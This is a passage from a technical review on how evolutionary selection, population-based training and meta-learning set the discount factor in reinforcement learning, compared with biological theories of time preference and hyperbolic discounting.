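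### Selection by energy, mating and death

In the 2008 study, a central program still selected which genes to copy. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2011) removed this central selection in *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*. No program computes a fitness score, and the robots don't share information about their performance.

Each robot hosts a group of virtual agents, which take turns controlling it for a limited time. During its turn, an agent learns to capture batteries and to mate, which means positioning the robot to exchange genes with another robot. A small neural network with evolved connections selects between these two skills based on the situation. The shaping rewards and learning settings also evolve.

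Selection depends on the agents' behaviour. An agent must recharge to stay alive, and it can reproduce only by mating with an agent that controls another robot. Its chance of producing an offspring depends on its energy level when it mates. Agents that mate often and with high energy therefore have more offspring.

This creates a choice between mating now and recharging first. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an offspring from each mating equals the battery's charge. An agent that mates ten times at 30% charge can expect three offspring. If it spends more time recharging and mates five times at 90%, it can expect 4.5. But if batteries are so scarce that it mates only three times at 90%, it can expect 2.7. Selection could favour recharging first or mating quickly, depending on how long a recharge takes.

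Offspring join the next generation whether their parent mated early or late in its turn, so the outer score should be close to an undiscounted count of offspring over a lifetime. Agents still have reason to hurry because their time is limited and their batteries may run out. Such a score should favour a high γ wherever looking ahead helps an agent forage or mate. However, each agent has only one lifetime to learn in, so selection also favours settings that produce a competent robot quickly.

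The thesis reports no evolved γ for this experiment either, so it does not show which effect was stronger. In simulation, the population did about as well as one with ordinary central selection, and better at the start. The temperature quickly evolved to zero. Across 20 simulation runs, λ was smaller where agents mated more often. Elfwing takes this as a sign that better shaping rewards had reduced the need for long-reaching corrections. Two real robots with the best evolved genes learned to forage and mate about as well as the simulated ones.

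An earlier experiment by the group shows that the selection rule affects which behavior evolves. Its robots had learned their basic skills beforehand, so no discount factor evolved. The robots captured more batteries when a central program selected for the number captured, and they mated more when genes spread through mating. The researchers evolved the robots for 40 generations in simulation and then for about ten more on three real robots, and battery captures increased on all three.

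Later experiments studied patience in behaviour directly. OIST's *FY2011 Annual Report* describes simulated robots that evolved into "roamers", which never waited for a mate, and "stayers", which sometimes did. Most populations ended up with only one type, but in a minority the two types coexisted stably. In *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies* (Elfwing and Doya, 2014), when robots could see both an energy source and a possible mate, some always went for the energy source, while others followed the mate if they had enough energy. Selection can therefore maintain different levels of patience in a single environment. However, a robot could wait for a mate without having a high γ, because of its evolved rewards or the network that chooses between its skills.

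### A discount factor for each state

In *Reinforcement learning with state-dependent discount factor*, Yoshida, Uchibe and Doya (2013) used an evolutionary algorithm to choose an agent's discount factor γ, which could differ between states of a small simulated environment. They devised a learning rule for such agents, called ExQ-learning, and proved that it converges to the best values under their new definition of return. Agents with state-dependent discount factors did better than agents with a single evolved γ.

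OIST's 2012 report uses a colour map to show the average discount factor for each state "after 50 evolutions", which could mean 50 generations or 50 separate runs. The text gives no numbers. The researchers had expected the pattern to reflect the structure of the environment, but it did not.

One possible reason is that very different discount factors can produce the same behaviour. When γ varies by state, the weight of a later reward is the product of the discount factors of the states leading to it. An agent that passes through states with factors of 0.9 and 0.5 gives the reward beyond them a weight of 0.45, and swapping the two factors leaves that weight the same. Unless the agent has a choice to make on the way from one state to the other, selection favours neither order. Averaging over many agents or runs would then obscure any remaining pattern.

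The researchers planned to penalize large parameters in the discount function, which should remove unhelpful differences in γ between states. The experiment suggests that varying γ can help, but it doesn't show that selection lengthened or shortened horizons.

### Twelve learners in competition

*Online Meta-learning by Parallel Algorithm Competition* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) gives the clearest figures. Its method, OMPAC, runs 12 copies of a learning program with slightly different settings, including γ. After each generation of 100 games, the best copy continues unchanged. OMPAC fills the other 11 places by selecting copies with probability proportional to their total, undiscounted score. Each setting in these 11 copies then has a 10% chance of a small random change. Selected copies keep what they have learned, as in PBT but unlike the robots' offspring.

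The researchers used two simplified versions of Tetris and three Atari games. The runs lasted 2,500 generations for Tetris on a 10 × 10 board and 2,000 for the other games. In every game γ started near 0.99, a horizon of 100 steps. The table gives the final average over the 12 copies.

| Game | Final γ | Effective horizon in steps | How γ changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SZ-Tetris (two shapes only) | 0.9908 | 109 | Stayed roughly level |
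| Tetris, 10 × 10 board | 0.9886 | 88 | Fell to about 0.98, then rose |
| Alien | 0.9953 | 213 | Fell for about 50,000 games, then rose |
| Amidar | 0.9880 | 83 | Stayed roughly level |
| Assault | 0.9973 | 370 | Rose throughout |

The horizon more than doubled in *Alien* and nearly quadrupled in *Assault*, but it changed by less than a fifth in the other three games. In two of the games it fell and later rose, which would fit the theory that the best γ increases with experience.

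Chance could also explain much of this. A mutation typically changes 1 − γ by about 5%, and a line of descent picks up roughly 200 mutations to γ in 2,000 generations. If γ had no effect on the score, about a third of lines would end with a horizon more than double or less than half its starting length. In about one in fifteen, the horizon would lengthen as much as it did in *Assault*. With only 12 copies, the whole population soon descends from one of them, so averaging across the population does not remove this drift.

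Selection clearly favoured a lower learning rate. The rate fell roughly tenfold in all five games, and chance alone would produce even an eightfold fall in fewer than one lineage in a hundred. The evidence that selection favoured a longer horizon is suggestive in *Assault* and weak in the other games.

OMPAC raised the final average score by 31% in SZ-Tetris, 84% in 10 × 10 Tetris and 83–177% in the Atari games. As with the soccer players, these gains don't show how much γ contributed.

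In another test, Elfwing and colleagues started SZ-Tetris agents with γ at 0.8 or 0.9. With fixed settings and a temperature that fell very slowly, these agents averaged 3 and 84 points, respectively. With OMPAC, both averaged close to 270. The researchers report only the scores, not the final γ, so it's unclear whether selection lengthened the agents' horizons. A faster fall in temperature could explain at least part of the improvement. The reward is at most 1 per step, so values can't exceed 5 at γ = 0.8, compared with 100 at γ = 0.99. With values this small, agents act too randomly unless the temperature is low.

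### Evolving rewards instead of discount factors

Doya (2019) argues that developers should let agents acquire the ability to survive and reproduce before giving them specific tasks. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) continues in this direction with a simulation in which rewards evolve. The paper uses the standard definition of the return, which includes the discount factor.

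Evolved rewards can change behaviour in ways that look like a change in γ. Suppose food is ten steps away, eating it gives a reward of 1, and each step carries a penalty of 0.05. At γ = 0.9, the discounted reward is about 0.35 and the discounted penalties total 0.33, so an animal should go. At γ = 0.85, the discounted reward is 0.20 and the penalties total 0.27, so it should stay. If the reward for food evolves from 1 to 2, the animal with γ = 0.85 should go too. A small enough step penalty would have the same effect.

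When ordinary rewards can evolve freely, selection can produce animals that walk a long way for food without raising γ. Potential-based shaping rewards can't do this, because they leave the best policy for each γ unchanged. An experiment on whether selection favors higher or lower γ would therefore have to keep the rewards fixed while γ evolves, or measure both γ and how long the animals will wait or walk.

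## How natural selection sets time preference, and how far the comparison holds

In experiments, Doya let selection act on learning settings but seldom reported which discount factors it produced. Biologists and economists have used mathematics to study how selection sets time preference, comparing how much an offspring adds to an animal's line of descent if it is produced later rather than now.

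### Death and population growth

An offspring produced later adds less to the parent's fitness because the parent may die before producing it and because, in a growing population, it will be a smaller share of a larger total.

Suppose each person has a 1% chance of dying in any year, and the population grows by 1% a year. Someone can have a child now or in ten years. The chance of living that long is 90.4%. Meanwhile, a population of 1,000 grows to 1,105, so one child falls from 0.1% of the total to 0.0905%. The later child therefore counts for 0.904 × 0.905 ≈ 0.82 as much as the earlier one. For a delay of one year, the calculation is

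γ = (chance of surviving the year) / (growth factor of the population) = 0.99 / 1.01 ≈ 0.98

That is a discount rate of about 2% a year, or an effective horizon of about 50 years.

Collins (2013), in *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*, traces the growth part of this argument to the biologist Ronald Fisher, who compared a growing population to money earning compound interest. In his comparison, a birth is the loan of a life, which the child repays by having offspring.

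Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, derive the general rule. In their model, a person of age 1 has x₁ children on average, a person of age 2 has x₂, and so on. Selection favours the schedule of births that makes its carriers multiply fastest, and γ is the number that solves

1 = γx₁ + γ²x₂ + γ³x₃ + …

This sum has the same form as an agent's discounted return, with births in place of rewards.

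The death rate does not appear in the equation. If the yearly risk of death rises from 1% to 2% at every age and births stay the same, population growth falls from 1% to about zero, and γ remains 0.98. A danger that strikes all ages equally therefore does not favour impatience, even though it kills more people before they can benefit from waiting. This reasoning does not cover dangers that strike particular ages. *Timing of mortality during development alters the evolution of aging* describes a model in which lower mortality late in life strengthens selection for slow ageing, while lower mortality early in life weakens it by speeding up population growth.

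In a fast-breeding animal, nearly all the discounting can come from population growth. *A Model of the Effect of Uncertainty* works this out for nematode worms in the laboratory, where few die before they finish breeding. An egg takes 64.4 hours to become a laying adult, which then lays 5.3 eggs an hour until it has laid 327. The value of an egg halves with every 10.3 hours of delay, which gives a horizon of about 15 hours.

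The theory fits people less well. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates that 1% of ten-year-olds and 4% of sixty-year-olds died each year during human evolution, while the population barely grew. These figures imply discount rates of 1–4% a year, or horizons of 25 to 100 years. But studies of people today have found rates as high as 12–20%, or horizons of roughly six to nine years.

Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, also derived a rate of about 2% a year, but by a different argument, in which the value of a benefit halves with each generation. The example above gives the same figure only by coincidence, because its rates were chosen for easy arithmetic. Robson and Szentes's *Evolution of Time Preference* criticises Rogers's measure of reproductive value.

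### Disasters that strike everyone at once

Robson and Samuelson attribute part of the gap to risks that a whole population shares, such as droughts, epidemics and failed food supplies. These risks raise the discount rate above the sum of average mortality and long-run growth.

Suppose that in an ordinary year 1% of people die and the population grows by 2%. About one year in 35, a disaster also kills half of the survivors, whatever their age, which cancels 35 years of growth and keeps the population level in the long run. Selection favours a discount rate of 3%, the sum of mortality and growth in an ordinary year. The disaster does not affect this rate because it halves the families of both the people who had children early and those who waited, so it does not change which group is ahead. Using long-run averages instead would give a rate of 2.4%, because average mortality is 2.4% a year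 and average growth is zero.

Robson and Samuelson conclude that high human discount rates are not puzzling. They are right about the direction, but the size is doubtful. Present-day hunter-gatherer groups often grow by a little over 2% a year in good times. Adding mortality of 1–4% gives a discount rate of roughly 3–6%, well below 12%.

Shared risks can also make the discount rate change with age. If disasters affect the survival of different age groups separately but to a similar extent, the rate falls as people get older. If disasters affect newborns differently depending on their parents' age, the rate can rise. In both cases the rate depends on a person's age, not on the delay before a reward, so people would keep to their earlier plans.

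### A risk of unknown size

People often change their plans. Many would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, yet choose the larger sum if both payments were a year further away. A hyperbolic discount curve can produce this reversal, unlike a single γ.

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed how a hyperbolic discount curve can arise from uncertainty about the hazard rate, λ, which is the risk per unit of time that a reward will never arrive. Death is only one possible cause. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of an animal whose food store another animal may raid.

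With a known hazard, the chance that the reward survives for a time t is e^(−λt), which is ordinary discounting with γ = e^(−λ). With an unknown hazard, the animal should average this chance over the possible values of λ. If higher hazards are exponentially less likely and the average hazard is k, the result is exactly

1 / (1 + kt)

The table compares the two cases for an average hazard of 0.05 per step.

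| Delay in steps | Weight with a known hazard | Weight with an unknown hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.00005 | 0.09 |

The weights differ most at long delays. A reward that has lasted 100 steps probably faces a low hazard, so it is likely to last another 100.

Robson and Samuelson object that this approach takes total consumption as the goal of evolution without deriving that goal from population growth. In their model, later births count for less even without uncertainty. They also prefer to separate what people want from the risk of not getting it. Sozou's result therefore explains why a hyperbolic curve can be sensible, but it doesn't show that selection produced the human curve.

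### From hazards to Atari

In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, William Fedus and colleagues carried Sozou's argument into reinforcement learning. Bootstrapping normally requires a single γ, so they used the fact that a hyperbolic curve is a weighted average of ordinary discount curves:

1 / (1 + kt) = the average of γ^(kt) over all γ between 0 and 1

Their agent learns values for several discount factors at once and combines them into an approximate hyperbolic value.

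The hyperbolic agent was first tested on Pathworld, a toy problem in which the agent chooses once among several paths. Path i is i² steps long and gives i points at the end. Training has no hazard, but each test run has a hidden hazard rate, drawn at random with an average of 0.05 per step. An agent with γ = 0.975 still picks the best path but misjudges others. For example, it would value a 100-step path that gives 10 points at 0.80, when the average reward is 1.67. The hyperbolic agent's values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for the single discount factors tested.

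This advantage depends on knowing how the hazards vary. When the researchers drew the hazards from a uniform distribution with the same average, the error was 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for the agent with γ = 0.975.

Adding the method to Rainbow, a strong descendant of DQN, raised scores on 14 of 19 randomly chosen Atari games, with three runs per game. An agent that learned the same set of horizons but chose its actions with a single γ showed no significant difference in performance. The improvement therefore came from learning several horizons, not from acting on hyperbolic values.

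This result is unsurprising, because hyperbolic discounting should help most when the hazard varies between episodes and the agent can't observe it, whereas Atari games are largely repetitive. The result also supports the reviewer's explanation of Xu and colleagues' meta-gradient gains, that a network improves by learning about more than one horizon. But evidence that several horizons help a network learn does not show which horizon selection would favour.

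### What a limited learner should want

Mortality and population growth determine how much later offspring contribute to fitness. But an animal that has to learn may do better with a discount factor γ different from the one these rates imply. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto similarly argued that a learning agent may do better with a reward function that differs from the fitness function.

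*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) distinguishes an agent's fitness from the rewards it learns from. An outer search tries thousands of reward functions, lets agents learn with each one, and keeps the function whose agents achieve the highest fitness. In one test, agents gained fitness only while they were not hungry, but they could not eat when thirsty. The best of 3,240 reward functions penalised thirst, although drinking added nothing directly to fitness. Too large a penalty lowered fitness because agents drank so often that they ate too little.

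A foraging test in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* shows a much larger effect. A worm lies at the end of one of three corridors, and the agent cannot see it until they share a square. Each time the agent eats, a new worm appears at one of the other two ends. The agent plans with a model based only on its current view, which leaves out information it needs. The table gives the average number of worms eaten in a lifetime of 10,000 steps.

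| What the agent finds rewarding | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moves at random | 60.5 |
| Mostly actions it has not tried recently, plus eating | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because its model predicted food in places where it had found food before. Adding a reward for actions it had neglected kept it searching. Singh and colleagues conclude that good rewards compensate for an agent's limits. An agent with a perfect model and unlimited time could learn directly from fitness.

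The same reasoning applies to γ, although this is an inference, since Singh and colleagues used γ = 0.99 throughout and never searched for a better value. They do stress that γ belongs to the agent and is not used to calculate fitness. A lifetime count of worms gives full weight to the last worm, but a high γ also magnifies the errors of an agent that is still learning, so the γ that leads to the most worms could be well below 1. It could also be higher than fitness implies, if a longer horizon corrected some other fault.

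A reward function can also prepare an agent for something it has not yet experienced. In another of their tests, food appeared only in the second half of the agent's life, inside boxes that the agent had to open. The best reward function encouraged opening boxes from the start, so agents already knew how to get the food when it appeared. No value of γ could have had this effect, because an agent that has never encountered food cannot predict it.

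Limits on learning might also help explain why people and animals discount more steeply than mortality and growth imply. *Evolutionary origins of temporal discounting* (Villmoare, Klein and colleagues, 2024) argues that a preference for short-term rewards is often suboptimal. The paper contrasts this preference with bodily development, which organisms carry out efficiently over months or years. Development does not require an animal to predict the results of its choices, so the contrast fits a learning explanation, but it does not rule out others.

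### Comparing nature and training

The table sets out what each part of the evolutionary argument corresponds to in training and how it should affect γ.

| In nature | In training | Likely effect on the trained γ | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Outer score | Up, if the score counts whole games without discounting | Published for rewards, inferred for γ |
| Mortality | End of an episode | Little, because agents learn this risk | Link to discounting published, effect on γ inferred |
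| Mortality | Replacement by a copy | Almost none directly | Inferred |
| Population growth | Fixed population size | Almost none directly | Published for animals, inferred for training |
| Generation time | Selection interval | Down if short, up if long | Published for other settings, inferred for γ |
| Inherited genes | Copied networks | Up as skill accumulates | Inferred |

Human time preference and discounting in reinforcement learning operate on very different timescales. At 15 decisions a second, a discount rate of 2% a year corresponds to a horizon of about 24 billion steps, while Agent57's longest horizon was 10,000 steps. Human rates of death and population growth therefore don't justify using γ = 0.99 in a video game. If an outer loop selects such a value, the cause must be something else, most likely the difficulty of learning.

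In a growing population, an animal's lifetime number of offspring doesn't fully measure its fitness, because early births count for more. An outer score taken over a whole game counts early and late rewards equally, so selection on it more strongly favours a long horizon, as far as the agent can learn to use one. Meta-gradient methods are an exception, because their designers put a discount into the outer score by hand.

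An animal cannot learn its risk of death from dying, so its inherited patience may have to reflect that risk. A game-playing agent experiences the end of thousands of games, and its critic learns to predict less reward where the game is likely to end. If a game has a 1% chance of ending at each step, an agent with γ = 1 acts as if it discounted at 0.99. Lowering its γ to 0.99 would count the risk twice. A reward 100 steps away would then have a weight of 13% instead of 37%. The risk of a game ending can therefore make an agent act less patiently without causing selection to favor a lower γ.

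In Jaderberg and colleagues' version of population-based training, an agent's average risk of replacement is 20% per comparison. Even with a comparison every million steps, that risk is equivalent to a horizon of 5 million steps, which gives an agent almost no reason to prefer a point now to one a minute later.

This discount remains even when the population size is fixed. In Robson and Samuelson's model, crowding can raise mortality until growth stops. The 2% discount rate in the first example would then come entirely from mortality, and γ would stay the same. In PBT, each new copy likewise replaces an existing member, so a copy made one comparison later is worth about 20% less on average. But this discount applies to the timing of copies, which may be millions of steps apart, not to the timing of points within a game.

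**Generation time and selection interval.** Birth schedules gradually reduce the value of late offspring, whereas a PBT comparison does not directly count any improvement that comes after it. This preference for quick gains could keep γ low when the interval between comparisons is short. A short life can have a similar effect on animals. Singh and colleagues note that lifetime fitness usually depends more on how efficiently an agent learns than on how well it would eventually perform.

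Most animals inherit none of their parents' learned skills. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, for instance, simulated animals inherit the rewards they learn from but must learn how to behave during their own lives. A γ that evolves under these conditions has to suit both beginners and experts, unless it changes with age. A PBT population copies trained networks, so it goes through the beginner stage only once and can then move to a higher γ.

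In the same simulation, the evolved rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food, which suggests that selection can't stabilize every parameter. If γ makes little difference to success, it may also drift.

Both evolution and learning can make patience increase with age, but for different reasons. Rogers predicts that young adults should discount the future faster than their elders, and Robson and Samuelson show how shared risks could have this effect. In a learning agent, the best γ rises because the agent's errors shrink. A rising γ in a PBT population is therefore not evidence that the population follows the evolutionary rule. The two explanations lead to different predictions for old age. Robson and Samuelson expect discount rates to rise again as the risk of death increases, whereas an agent that keeps improving in an unchanging game should not need a lower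 γ.
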